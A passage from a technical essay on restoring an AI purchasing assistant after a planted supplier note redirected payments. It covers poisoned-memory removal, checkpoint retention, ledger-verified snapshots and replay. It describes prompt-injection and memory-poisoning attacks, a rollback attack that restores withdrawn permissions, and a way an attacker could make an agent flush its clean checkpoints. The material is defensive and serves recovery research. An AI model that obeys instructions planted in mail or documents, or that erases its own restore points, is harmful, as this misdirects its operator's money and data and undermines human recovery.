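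$$\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R,$$

where $E$ measures how much of the planted material the procedure eradicates, $U$ how much usefulness the memory retains, and $R$ how well the repaired memory resists the return of the attack. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$, which is low if either is low. Doing nothing scores zero because $E=0$, and so does wiping the memory because $U=0$. A procedure that removed every planted entry but half the memory's usefulness would score about 0.67 if nothing came back.

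Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. It removed all the direct, laundered, dormant and procedural entries. A set of content detectors from OWASP, a software-security organisation, scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing. Like Karunanidhi's screening of incoming memories, the detectors were poor at catching plausible false statements.

The entangled entries put a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate record from a trusted source. No procedure removed any of them without also destroying legitimate content. Munirathinam therefore supplies a recovery tool that sets aside suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person to review. Its deletions are reversible by default, which is useful if the company removes the wrong record. But a reversible deletion only marks a record and leaves it in the store, so every search has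 to exclude marked records, and Shen's results show that some systems fail to do this.

The 0.64 warrants some caution because Munirathinam built the benchmark, the recovery tool and the memory format whose source field the winning procedure uses. He acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation. The laundered entries must also have kept an untrusted label, or deletion by source would have missed them. That method would miss a claim that an attacker had disguised through the agent's own summary.

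The purchasing assistant relies on outside mail, so deleting everything from untrusted sources would remove most of its useful memory. Deleting only what came from the attacker's address would remove much less. That would include the note from day 0, but not the summary or the skill file unless they inherited the note's source label.

### Fading suspicious records instead of deleting them

If the company can't tell which records are bad, it could make suspicious ones harder to retrieve without deleting them. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a method called DREAM that does this automatically. Each record has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its similarity to the current request:

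$$\text{score}_i=w_i\cos(v_q,v_i).$$

Here $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the numerical encodings of the request and the record. DREAM adjusts the weights in repeated rounds:

1. It adds a little random noise to the encoding of every record.
2. It scores each record's stability by comparing the noisy encoding with the original and with the average of the whole memory.
3. It flags records whose stability is well below average and raises their suspicion score $s_i$, which also runs from 0 to 1.
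4. It reduces the weight of suspicious records and raises the weight of stable ones that have proved useful.

The reduction multiplies the weight by $e^{-\lambda_i}$, with

$$\lambda_i=\lambda_0(1+ks_i)(1-c_i).$$

The constants $\lambda_0$ and $k$ set how fast a record loses weight, and $c_i$ measures how useful and reliable the record has been in past tasks. With $\lambda_0=0.4$ and $k=10$, a record with the highest suspicion score and no history of usefulness keeps about 1% of its weight after one round.

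Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, using GPT-5.4-mini. DREAM cut the success rate of AgentPoison, a backdoor attack, from 100% to 2.1%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. On a second set of hospital records, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero and accuracy rose from 54.6% to 62.3%. DREAM also cut the success rate of MINJA, which uses ordinary-looking requests instead of special triggers, from 90.7% to 1.6% on the first set of records.

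These are strong results, and unlike the repairs by Chen's agents, they came with better performance on legitimate tasks. But a general question-answering agent's accuracy fell from 61% with the best settings to 32% when $k$ was too large. DREAM also assumes that only a small share of the memory is malicious.

It would probably do less well against the supplier note. The stability score depends entirely on a record's encoding, and two notes that differ only in an account number will have nearly the same score. By day 60, the false note has also contributed to several payments that appeared to succeed. If DREAM counts those payments as useful, $c_i$ will be high and the note will fade slowly or even gain weight.

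Taken literally, the update rule also reduces the weight of legitimate, stable records that have seldom been useful. At $\lambda_0=0.4$, a record with no suspicion and no history of usefulness loses about a third of its weight in each round. The record of a supplier that the company uses once a year could easily fade from memory this way.

Fading is most useful as a temporary measure while investigators work out what to delete. The record stays in the store, so any component that reads the files directly, such as a summariser, may ignore its reduced weight and copy the planted text into something new.

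### When removal is enough

The company can repair the memory in place, without a snapshot, if several conditions hold:

- It has identified every planted record, including fragments that look harmless separately. Searching for the account number won't find a record that contains only the attacker's address for order confirmations, which came in the same letter.
- It can find the derived records, either through complete provenance back to the onset or because the planted text is distinctive and the assistant copied it exactly.
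- It can separate the planted content from the legitimate content around it. Where the two share a record, a person has to edit the record or accept the loss.
- The deletion works everywhere the assistant reads, including search indexes and any store that it shares with other agents.
- The original letter is out of reach, so that the assistant can't read it and save the note again.
- The descendant set is small enough that deleting it costs less than a rollback.

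A planted instruction that someone notices within a day or two will often meet these conditions, since few later sessions have used it. After 60 days, the purchasing assistant's case meets only some of them. The account number is easy to find, and the company already knows about the note, the summary and the skill file. But the assistant has run hundreds of sessions since day 0. If the logs don't show which records those sessions loaded, the company can't confirm that its list of descendants is complete, and it needs a snapshot from before the contamination.

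## Choosing a restore point, and when only an old one will do

A restore point is useful to the company only if it predates the onset and still exists. On day 60, the newest one that qualifies is the monthly snapshot from day −10, and restoring it puts 70 days of work at risk.

If the dwell time is $d$ days and the snapshots around the onset are $g$ days apart, the company loses between $d$ and $d+g$ days of work. Here $d$ is 60 and $g$ is 30. Weekly snapshots would have limited the loss to 67 days, but no snapshot schedule can bring it below 60, because only earlier detection reduces $d$. To be sure of having a clean snapshot, the company must keep each snapshot for at least $d+g$ days.

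### How long agent tools keep their snapshots

Many agent tools save snapshots, usually called checkpoints, independently of a company's backup system. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such tools and described five in detail.

| Tool | When it saves a checkpoint | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, a general-purpose agent | before changing a file or running a command it recognises as destructive, once someone has switched checkpoints on | 20 per project and 500 MB in total |
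| Cline, a coding agent | after file changes and terminal commands | none |
| LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows | at each step of the workflow, if the developer has enabled saving | none |
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | after each finished task | none unless the developer sets one |
| E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud machines | when the developer's program requests it | none |

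Hermes limits checkpoints by number rather than age. It saves at most one per directory in each turn, so an agent that changes a project's files in ten turns a day would reach the limit of 20 in two days. The oldest checkpoint would predate an injection that went undetected for 60 days only if the agent changed files no more than about once every three days. Hermes also skips files larger than 10 MB, which might include a memory database.

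A limit on the number of checkpoints would also let an attacker easily destroy the clean ones. A planted instruction could have the agent make a trivial edit in each of 20 turns, and Hermes would discard every older checkpoint. Wu and colleagues don't report such an attack.

Having no default limit is better, but it doesn't guarantee that an old checkpoint exists. E2B saves a checkpoint only when a program triggers it, and anyone trying to reduce storage costs may delete the oldest copies first. Each of these tools also saves only part of what an agent depends on. They work well for undoing a mistake that the user notices within the hour, but recovering from a planted instruction that stays hidden for two months requires separate backups that are kept longer.

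Those backups need protection too. In 2025, ransomware groups attacked backup systems and deleted backups from cloud storage, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the company's ordinary login system, in storage that doesn't allow changes. No account that the purchasing assistant can use should therefore be able to delete a snapshot.

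### How long intruders go unnoticed

A company deciding how long to keep snapshots might start with the dwell times of ordinary intrusions. The median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got hired. Dwell times for intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, reached nearly 400 days.

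The purchasing company's schedule would cope with these cases very differently:

| Dwell time | Newest clean snapshot on the day of detection | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (overall median) | daily, 15 days old | 15 days |
| 60 days (the purchasing example) | monthly, 70 days old | 70 days |
| 122 days (median for espionage) | monthly, 130 days old | 130 days |
| 400 days (roughly BRICKSTORM) | none, since the oldest is 340 days old | everything |

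When the median case lasts 14 days, half last longer, so 30 days of daily snapshots provide less protection than the median might suggest.

These figures come from break-ins to company networks and may be a poor guide to planted instructions. An intruder usually has to run programs, use stolen accounts or keep a connection open, all of which can leave traces, but the supplier note involves none of these. It was discovered because a supplier wanted its money, so the dwell time depended largely on payment terms and the supplier's patience. If the instruction in the letter had been only to send copies of order confirmations, nobody would have missed anything, and the assistant might have gone on sending them for years.

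Mandiant's overall median also includes many intrusions by criminals who want quick results, and a ransom demand reveals an intrusion immediately. The espionage figure is probably a closer comparison for an instruction designed to stay hidden. It suggests keeping some snapshots for at least five months, and the BRICKSTORM cases support keeping some for more than a year.

### What can force the company further back

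The snapshot from day −10 is the newest candidate, but the company may have to reject it for several reasons.

The most common reason for needing an old restore point is probably that nobody can establish when the compromise began. If the attacker had already sent a letter on day −18, for example, the company would need the snapshot from day −40.

Good logs could settle the matter, but they may no longer exist. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, and points out that companies then can't see how a 400-day intrusion began. If the purchasing company keeps its session logs for 90 days, they reach back only to day −30. Investigators can then check what the assistant read between days −30 and −10, but not earlier, so they have no logs for the day −40 snapshot. An older snapshot is more likely to be clean because the attacker had less time to contaminate it, but the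 company may have less direct evidence about it.

Even complete logs are of little use if the assistant's own account could edit them, or if they list a trusted source for text that originally came from a stranger. In either case, a clean log for the weeks before day −10 does not justify restoring the day −10 snapshot.

Missing provenance has a similar effect, because the company has to accept or reject the day −10 snapshot as a whole. With a full provenance record, it could restore that snapshot, remove one doubtful note and everything derived from it, and keep the rest.

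Summaries are especially hard to clean because they mix good and bad material. Suppose each weekly supplier summary builds on the one before, and a false claim entered on day −18. Every later summary may repeat the claim in different words, and there is no reliable way to remove it. The company would have to rebuild from the last summary written before day −18.

There may also have been more than one injection. If a web page led the assistant on day −55 to treat a software vendor as a trusted source, both the day −10 and day −40 snapshots contain that instruction, and only day −70 predates it. The company needs the day −70 snapshot only if it can't cleanly remove the instruction from a newer one. If investigators can identify the vendor's entry and nothing derives from it, deleting it is much less disruptive than losing another 60 days.

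### Official advice on finding a known-good state

Recovery guides for ordinary intrusions also recommend dating the attack before choosing a backup. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives two hypothetical examples. After a data breach, the recovery team uses the incident timeline to determine the last known-good state of the data. After a ransomware attack, it uses the time of infection to identify suitable backups, and restores only those that pass its checks.

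Bartock and colleagues want investigators to have a basic idea of the attacker's goal and high confidence about how the attacker keeps access before recovery begins in earnest. Otherwise, they warn, the recovery is likely to fail or cost more than it should. They accept that investigators can't always find the full cause and that a deadline may force a company to act on incomplete information.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) supplements the 2016 guide and refers readers to it for more. It lists clean backups and rebuilt systems among the means of recovery, and says a company may even have to replace the hardware if a highly sophisticated attacker's methods remain partly unknown. NIST's current security framework also includes checking backups for corruption and signs of compromise before restoring them, an item reproduced in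 Cloudaware's *RC.RP-03*.

In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in four other countries released joint guidance on adopting agents. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, they advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. That principle is a good reason to pay for long retention, but it doesn't settle which snapshot the purchasing company should choose.

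The older advice mostly still applies. The company should work out when the attack happened and how it persists, and check the backup, but three differences matter.

In ordinary recovery, a company can wipe a server, reinstall the programs from the vendor's original copy and restore its data separately. An agent's memory is data that also directs the agent's behaviour, and no vendor has a clean copy of it. New hardware would not help either, because the company would copy the same memory onto it.

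The usual scans of a backup also can't detect the problem with the supplier note. NCCoE's *Data Integrity*, a project of NIST's cybersecurity centre, says businesses need confidence that recovered data is accurate, complete and free of malware. The note's file contains no malware and isn't corrupted, but the information in it is inaccurate.

Bartock and colleagues warn that starting recovery too early may alert an intruder, who can then change tactics. But a stored note can't detect the investigation, so the company has little reason to leave the assistant running to observe it. The attacker may eventually notice that the payments have stopped and write again, which is a reason to guard the inbox but not to delay recovery.

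### How ElephantAgent verifies a snapshot

An attacker who gained access to the backup storage might alter the day −40 snapshot itself. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, present a system that would detect this. It protects the material an agent treats as authoritative, namely its tool descriptions, standing instructions, conversation transcript and selected notes. If $C_t$ is this material after step $t$, a step being one completed request, the system works as follows:

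1. It computes $h_t=\mathcal{H}(C_t)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is a hash function. The result is a short fingerprint, and finding different material with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
2. It sends $h_t$ to a ledger on separate machines, where special hardware isolates the ledger program from the rest of the machine. The ledger only allows additions at the end, and returns a signed receipt for each one.
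3. Before the next request, it computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the ledger's latest entry. If they differ, the agent doesn't run.
4. During a recovery, it computes the fingerprint of the chosen snapshot and compares it with the signed receipt for that step. If they match, it restores the snapshot, starts a new ledger and closes the old one so that nobody can resume the contaminated state.

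The ledger has to be on other machines because rolling back the memory also rolls back anything stored beside it. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with a rollback attack. An early version of an agent's project file allowed an outside vendor to review code, and a later version withdrew that permission for confidential work. The attacker restored the early version without the user's knowledge. The user then asked the agent to submit a confidential patch to whichever service was currently authorised.

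The unprotected agent sent the patch to the outside vendor in all 10 trials. Four of five other defences also failed every time, and the fifth failed in 7 of 10. One of these five defences signs every memory entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures. ElephantAgent refused to run in all 10 trials.

This result also matters to a company that rolls back deliberately. An old snapshot with no hostile text can still cause harm, because it restores permissions that the company has since withdrawn. The further back the company goes, the more permissions it has to withdraw again before the assistant restarts.

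To test recovery, Jin and colleagues had an agent read a release notice for a software package. The notice contained an attacker's request that the agent include its current work in its next message. Each session had five recorded steps, and the request entered at step 3. ElephantAgent did not block it because the text arrived through a normal tool and the ledger recorded each step as legitimate.

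The researchers then gave the verified history to an auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to find the first step where an unwanted directive appeared. It named step 3 in all 10 sessions and flagged nothing in 10 clean ones. ElephantAgent then restored step 2 in all 10. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds, including 1.61 seconds to confirm that the ledger's machines were genuine. These times don't appear to include the auditor's reading of the history. The results were the same in 10 more trials where the attacker placed the request in a local file that ElephantAgent does not protect.

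Restoring a verified snapshot is quick, but the auditor has a difficult decision to make. A five-step history with one out-of-place command is easy to audit, but the purchasing assistant has hundreds of sessions, and the attacker's letter looks like routine supplier mail. An auditor looking for unwanted directives might notice the request to copy order confirmations to a new address but miss the changed bank account, because it seems a plausible fact, as did the 360 false memories that Karunanidhi's screening accepted.

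If the auditor chooses a step that is too late, ElephantAgent will restore a contaminated snapshot with a valid receipt. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a receipt proves only that the snapshot is exactly what the agent had at that step, and that the first bad step may have come much earlier. They suggest periodic audits, which would at least shorten the history an auditor has to examine after an attack. They also note that recovery discards legitimate updates made after the chosen step, which the user can then reapply.

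### How far testing can raise confidence

Most companies will use several imperfect checks to judge whether a snapshot is clean. They can search it for known malicious text, run the old assistant on test requests, and have someone compare important records with contracts and other outside documents. Repeated tests are the easiest to automate, but there is a limit to how much they can show.

Suppose that, before testing, the company puts the chance that the day −10 snapshot is contaminated at one in three. It also thinks that half of the possible contaminations would never show up in response to the requests it plans to test, because some other request triggers them. If the snapshot behaves well in enough runs, the company can rule out the half that would have shown up. The chance that the snapshot is still contaminated is then

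$$\frac{\frac13\times\frac12}{\frac13\times\frac12+\frac23}=\frac15.$$

The company can be 80% confident that the snapshot is clean, and running the same requests another thousand times won't raise that figure. Testing new kinds of requests might, and so might having a person read the supplier records. The starting figures are guesses, but confidence will be limited in this way whenever the tests can't detect some of the possible contamination.

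An older snapshot is more likely to be clean to begin with, because the attacker would have had to start earlier to compromise it. The calculation below uses the company's estimates of a 95% chance that the day −40 snapshot is clean and a 99% chance for day −70.

### Weighing lost work against a relapse

A relapse is the return of the malicious behaviour after the company thought it had recovered. Suppose that each lost day of work costs the company 1,000, and that a relapse would cost 300,000 in stolen payments and a second recovery. If a snapshot is $a$ days old and has a probability $q$ of being clean, its expected loss is

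$$L=c\,a+(1-q)K,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a lost day and $K$ the cost of a relapse.

| Snapshot | Lost days | Chance it is clean | Cost of lost work | Expected cost of relapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −10 | 70 | 80% | 70,000 | 60,000 | 130,000 |
| Day −40 | 100 | 95% | 100,000 | 15,000 | 115,000 |
| Day −70 | 130 | 99% | 130,000 | 3,000 | 133,000 |

Day −40 is the best choice. The newest candidate carries too much risk of a relapse, and restoring the oldest would lose another month of work for a small gain in safety.

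The result changes if the company can rebuild some of the lost work. Contracts, supplier mail and payment records still exist outside the assistant, and the company might recover 80% of the value from them. If rebuilding costs nothing, each lost day now costs only 200:

| Snapshot | Cost of lost work | Expected cost of relapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day −10 | 14,000 | 60,000 | 74,000 |
| Day −40 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
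| Day −70 | 26,000 | 3,000 | 29,000 |

The oldest of the three restore points is now the best choice. Going back to day −40 instead of day −10 loses 30 more days but reduces the expected cost of a relapse by 45,000, so it is worthwhile if a lost day costs less than 1,500. Going back further to day −70 loses another 30 days and reduces the expected cost by only another 12,000, so it is worthwhile only if a lost day costs less than 400.

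Rebuilding is unlikely to be free. If staff time adds more than 200 for each lost day, the total cost per day exceeds 400 and day −40 is again the best restore point. Rebuilding can also bring back the planted instruction if the material used includes the attacker's letter. The table does not include this risk.

The other figures aren't fixed either. If the company doesn't rebuild, the day −10 snapshot becomes the best choice once the company is more than 85% sure that it is clean. Checking the snapshot's supplier records against signed contracts might give the company that confidence, and would probably take far less than 30 days of work.

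The company could also reduce the cost of a relapse, perhaps from 300,000 to 30,000, by having an employee phone the supplier before the assistant pays any new account. The expected loss would then be 76,000 for day −10, 101,500 for day −40 and 130,300 for day −70. But the call protects only payments. An instruction to send documents to the attacker would still work, so the 30,000 estimate is reasonable only if payments are the main danger.

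A very old snapshot makes sense only when a relapse would be extremely costly. Restoring the oldest one available, from day −280, would lose 340 days of work. Even if it were certainly clean, it would be a better choice than day −70 only if a relapse cost more than 21 million, or 4.2 million if 80% of the work could be rebuilt for free. An assistant with access to a large company's accounts could cause losses that large. A company that might not survive a relapse should probably be more cautious than this calculation implies, because it is based only on the average loss.

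If the company can't be confident that any snapshot is clean, it can start again with an empty memory. This loses all the accumulated work, but the company then has to check only the records it chooses to put back, along with the assistant's configuration and skill files.

The company can switch to a different snapshot later, as long as it has kept a copy of each one. It could restart the assistant from day −70 with no authority to make payments, while investigators continue to examine the snapshots from days −40 and −10. If one of those proves trustworthy, the company can switch to it and recover a month or two of work, though it would then have to carry over whatever the assistant had done since the restart.

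## Replaying the legitimate work lost in a rollback

When the company restores the clean snapshot from day −10, the assistant loses 70 days of records, most of them legitimate. Replay can recover much of that work. The company removes the attacker's letter from the inputs that arrived after the snapshot and runs the rest through the restored assistant in their original order. The assistant rereads the suppliers' mail and the employees' requests, and writes new notes, summaries and skill files without the false account number.

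Copying the old records into the restored memory would be quicker than replay, but some of them contain the number. Replay reuses only the assistant's inputs and discards what the assistant produced from them.

### Earlier systems for email and Linux

Replaying legitimate work after a rollback predates AI agents. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that used this method to let administrators recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. A program between the users and the server logged each request before the server processed it. To recover, an administrator restored an old copy of the whole server (rewind), fixed the fault (repair) and ran the logged requests again (replay). The log recorded what each user had asked for, such as the deletion of a particular message, but not the resulting changes to the server's files, because the fault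 might have corrupted those.

Replay could change things that people had already seen. A message that someone read on Monday might disappear after the corrected spam filter processed it. The system therefore compared the replayed output with the original. If a message or folder had changed or vanished, the system usually left an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox.

Users might also have acted on the old output, for example by deleting a message because of text that the replay then changed. In that case the system would typically cancel the deletion, tell the user and let them decide again. The system didn't retry a request that the user knew had failed the first time, since the user had probably found another way.

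*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a Linux system that adapts replay to recovery from attacks. Retro logs which files each program action reads and writes. Once an administrator has identified the attacker's first action, Retro cancels it, restores the files it changed, and reruns a later action only if its inputs are now different. For example, suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file and another user then logs in. The login reads that file but depends only on the user's own entry, which the attack did not change, so Retro does not rerun it. In a test where the attacker had changed the administrator's password, this check cut the number of processes to repair from 430 to 1.

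Retro repaired all ten attacks in the tests. Six repairs needed no human help, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo some work by hand. In one of the last two, the attacker had targeted the program that handles remote logins. Every later login depended on that program, so an administrator would have had to redo them all, which Kim and colleagues concede is impractical on a real system. They assume that administrators will notice such wide-reaching attacks promptly.

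An agent's memory is closer to that login program than to the password file. Hermes always loads its memory, so one false note changes the input to every later session, and a check like Retro's would spare almost none of them from replay. The check would spare more sessions on an agent that searches its memory. If a session never fetched the false note or anything made from it, its inputs were unaffected, and the company can keep that session's records.

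### The minimum number of steps

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, work out how much of an agent's history a replay can reuse. They treat the history as a sequence of steps:

$$R_t=F(R_{t-1},o_t),\qquad t=1,\dots,T.$$

Here $R_t$ is the agent's state after step $t$, including its working context, notes, summaries and pending plans. The input $o_t$ is whatever arrives from outside at that step, and $F$ is the model and its software together. The malicious text $z$ first arrives at step $\tau$. An exact recovery must produce the state the agent would have reached if $z$ had never arrived and every other input had stayed the same.

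The steps before $\tau$ don't need to be replayed. The real agent and an imaginary clean one start in the same state and receive the same inputs through step $\tau-1$, so a snapshot from that step is exactly the state the clean agent would have had.

From step $\tau$ onwards, the company can't be certain that any record is clean. Each step computes the new state from the whole of the previous one, so $z$ might have influenced any later record. Many of these records will be harmless, probably including the price list that the assistant saved on day 35. But to certify the price list, someone would have to show that the model didn't use $z$ when writing it. That requires a method for tracing each piece of the output to particular pieces of the input, and the proof assumes that no such method is available.

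An exact recovery therefore has to run at least

$$T-\tau+1$$

steps again in the worst case. The stored states from step $\tau$ onwards all belong to the contaminated history, and each run of $F$ moves the clean history forward by only one step. (If $z$ happened to change nothing, the stored states would still be good, which is why this is a worst case.) Replay from a snapshot taken at step $\tau-1$ needs exactly this many steps, so no other exact method can guarantee fewer.

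The figures below are for a history of 600 steps.

| Step at which the injection arrived | Steps to replay | Saving compared with restarting from step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 51 | 11.8 times fewer |
| 300 | 301 | 2.0 times fewer |
| 100 | 501 | 1.2 times fewer |

Replaying the legitimate work takes a small fraction of the effort of restarting if someone notices the injection quickly, but most of that saving is lost if the injection goes undetected for a long time.

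The company may care more about the number of steps than about the ratio. Suppose the assistant runs ten sessions a day, and each session counts as one step. That makes 600 sessions in the 60 days since the letter. The newest clean snapshot is ten days older than the letter, so the replay has to cover another 100 sessions, or 700 in all. They have to run one at a time, because each session reads the memory left by the previous one. At five minutes each, they would take about 58 hours, which is manageable after a theft. Getting the right records from the replay is harder.

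Yao and colleagues prove that it will under three assumptions:

- The agent always produces the same output from the same state and input, or the company can reproduce whatever randomness is involved.
- Apart from the removal of $z$, the inputs in the replay are the ones that the agent would have received if $z$ had never arrived.
- The agent has taken no irreversible action outside the system since step $\tau$, so the company can restore the environment in which its tools operate.

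The purchasing assistant breaks the last assumption, because it has already paid the attacker. A real agent will probably break the others as well.

### Replay compared with deletion

Researchers have only recently begun to measure replay on AI agents. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, covered 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found only 27 that offered any rollback mechanism. None of the works it classified reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it took.

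Yao and colleagues have since tested replay on 280 short episodes adapted from three benchmarks. In each episode, the agent does some ordinary work and then receives a particular piece of text, such as a home address, through its memory or a tool. It uses the text in an answer and sometimes also in a summary or a plan. The researchers then applied one of several remedies and gave the agent a new task. They counted a leak if the text appeared in the agent's answer, a tool request or a new memory. They also compared the agent's tool use with that of an agent that had never received the text, where a distance of 0 means no difference. Finally, they measured the average number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, that each remedy had to recompute.

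| Remedy | Leaks on the three benchmarks | Distance from a clean agent | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86%, 100%, 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source, keep derived records | 84%, 94%, 39% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and derived records | none | 0.22 | 36 |
| Delete the exact text everywhere and rebuild the session | none | 0.39 | 220 |
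| Restart from the beginning | none | 0 | 1,235 |
| Restart, reusing cached work | none | 0 | 202 |
| Selective replay | none | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect because the text was still in the open session. Deleting the record would help the purchasing assistant more, since it starts each session fresh, but the summary and skill file would still contain the false number.

The instruction to forget looked moderately effective until the researchers asked more probing questions, such as what the agent had been told to forget. With six such questions, all 30 episodes sampled from each benchmark leaked.

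Removing the source and all derived records stopped the leaks, but the agent still behaved differently from a clean one because it had lost summaries and plans that a clean agent would have had. Replay created new ones, which is the main reason to prefer it to deletion if the company can supply the right inputs.

Another test measured influence that a text search would miss. The user had asked the agent to avoid a provider and later withdrew the request. The agent then had to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. An agent that had never received the request avoided the provider in 32% of trials. After each of the memory deletion, the instruction to forget and the removal of the exact text, the agent still avoided the provider in every trial and never mentioned the reason. After replay, it avoided the provider in 32% of trials.

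Removing exact text did nearly as well as replay (35%) once the researchers added the provider's name to the list of words to delete and applied the list to every derived record. The company can do the same with the account number, which it knows exactly, but not with any other habits the assistant may have picked up from the letter.

Replay recomputed 9.3 times fewer tokens than a full restart, but only 1.5 times fewer than a restart that reused cached work. Even that smaller saving came from a favourable set-up, in which half of the turns after the injected text arrived did not depend on it and the software was told which ones. When every later turn depended on the text, replay had no advantage over the cached restart.

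The episodes were also far shorter than the assistant's history, with 12 turns after the text arrived, and the models were small (the main one was Llama-3.1-8B). Within those limits, replay with matching random seeds reproduced the full restart token for token in all 450 samples. With different seeds, the researchers detected no difference in behaviour, though they note that this doesn't prove there was none.

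### Replaying only the affected records

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) tests recovery across four sessions, which is closer to the company's problem. The study is small and self-published, and Uyar tells the recovery program which record is bad.

Uyar ran eight scenarios of four sessions each, with two kinds of memory, one made of separate notes and the other a running summary. In the first session, an agent reads a malicious file and saves notes. It does ordinary work in the second, and recovery takes place after that session. In the third, the agent gets a task that the attack targets, and in the fourth it gets a question that depends on a legitimate fact from earlier. Uyar used fixed rules instead of a language model so that anyone could reproduce the results exactly.

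Uyar's rollback restores a checkpoint and replays everything since. Selective replay deletes the records derived from the bad one and reruns only the steps that wrote them. If that isn't safe, the program does a full rollback instead. The table gives the results for attacks with an explicit malicious instruction.

| Method | Attack still works? | Accuracy on the legitimate fact | Model calls, separate notes | Model calls, running summary |
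|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the bad record | no | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wipe the memory | no | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete derived records, no replay | no | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback and full replay | no | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | no | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

The agent makes 8 calls even when nobody attempts a recovery, so rollback added 9 calls (17 in total) and selective replay added 1 (9 in total). Comparing only the totals understates the difference.

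With running summaries, selective replay fell back to rollback every time and saved nothing. The program usually classified rewriting a summary on its own as unsafe. The company's weekly supplier summary would probably have the same problem if each edition builds on the last.

The scores in the accuracy column seem to depend both on whether the fact survived and on whether an active attack prevented the agent from answering correctly. The agent that received no recovery also scored zero, although nobody had removed anything from its memory.

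Uyar then tried a real model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on two of the scenarios that used separate notes. The attack succeeded in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with selective replay. The repaired agents also answered the later questions correctly. In the travel scenario, the malicious file directed reimbursement questions to a restricted document. The agent had saved that instruction and, separately, a genuine $45 daily limit on contractors' meals. Selective replay deleted four records, reran two writing steps and kept the meal limit.

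These results show that the procedure can work with a real model, but not that it uses fewer resources than a rollback, because Uyar didn't run a live rollback for comparison. The live tests with running summaries were less stable, and Uyar doesn't count them as evidence.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested whether an agent corrects fewer answers when it replays fewer steps. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and again told the program which memories were faulty. Selective replay corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases, using 5.7 model calls on average. Replaying nearly every step corrected 84.0% and took 24 calls.

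The extra calls made repairs more likely to last. When the researchers put the same request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory, the error returned in 26.6% of the corrected cases after selective replay and in 7.1% after the broader replay. Most of the returning errors came from outdated records that an agent had failed to delete or update. The published percentages imply that, after selective replay, the error returned in only about 9% of the corrected cases with other causes, which include the planted ones. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so these differences are approximate.

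The method's rule for keeping derived records would be dangerous for the purchasing company. To avoid unnecessary work, the program keeps a derived record if at least one of its sources is not known to be faulty, even if that source supports only part of the record. In the tests, 141 of 143 candidates passed. The company's weekly supplier summary would also pass, because the assistant made it partly from other suppliers' genuine delivery dates. The skill file and payment plan that came from the summary would pass too, leaving the false account number in use. For planted facts, rebuilding any record with even one bad source is safer.

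### Outputs that vary

A hosted model may give different answers to the same request even with its randomness setting at zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to small rounding differences that depend on how the provider batches requests, and adds that some current models may not accept the setting. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did repeat its answers exactly, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee repetition even on a local system. The provider may also have replaced the model since day 0.

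Small variations add up over a long replay. If each replayed session has a 99% chance of producing a record equivalent to the one that a clean agent would have written, and the sessions vary independently, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.99^{51}\approx 60\%\quad\text{for 51 sessions, and}\quad 0.99^{501}\approx 0.7\%\quad\text{for 501.}$$

Most differences will be in wording. But in a replayed session, the assistant could also misread a price it read correctly the first time, and later sessions would build on the mistake. Employees have worked with the old records for weeks and may have corrected some of them, while nobody has checked the new ones. If the company can show that an old record had no contaminated source, it should probably keep that record rather than regenerate it.

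Recording the model's outputs doesn't solve this. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records model calls and tool results, then replays some parts of a run from the record while running others live. On six recorded failures with simulated model calls, full replays were identical in all 20 repetitions. Replay is useful for reconstructing what the assistant did on day 9, but to recover, the company wants to replace the recorded outputs from affected sessions, so the model has to produce new ones.

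### Web pages and logs that have changed or gone

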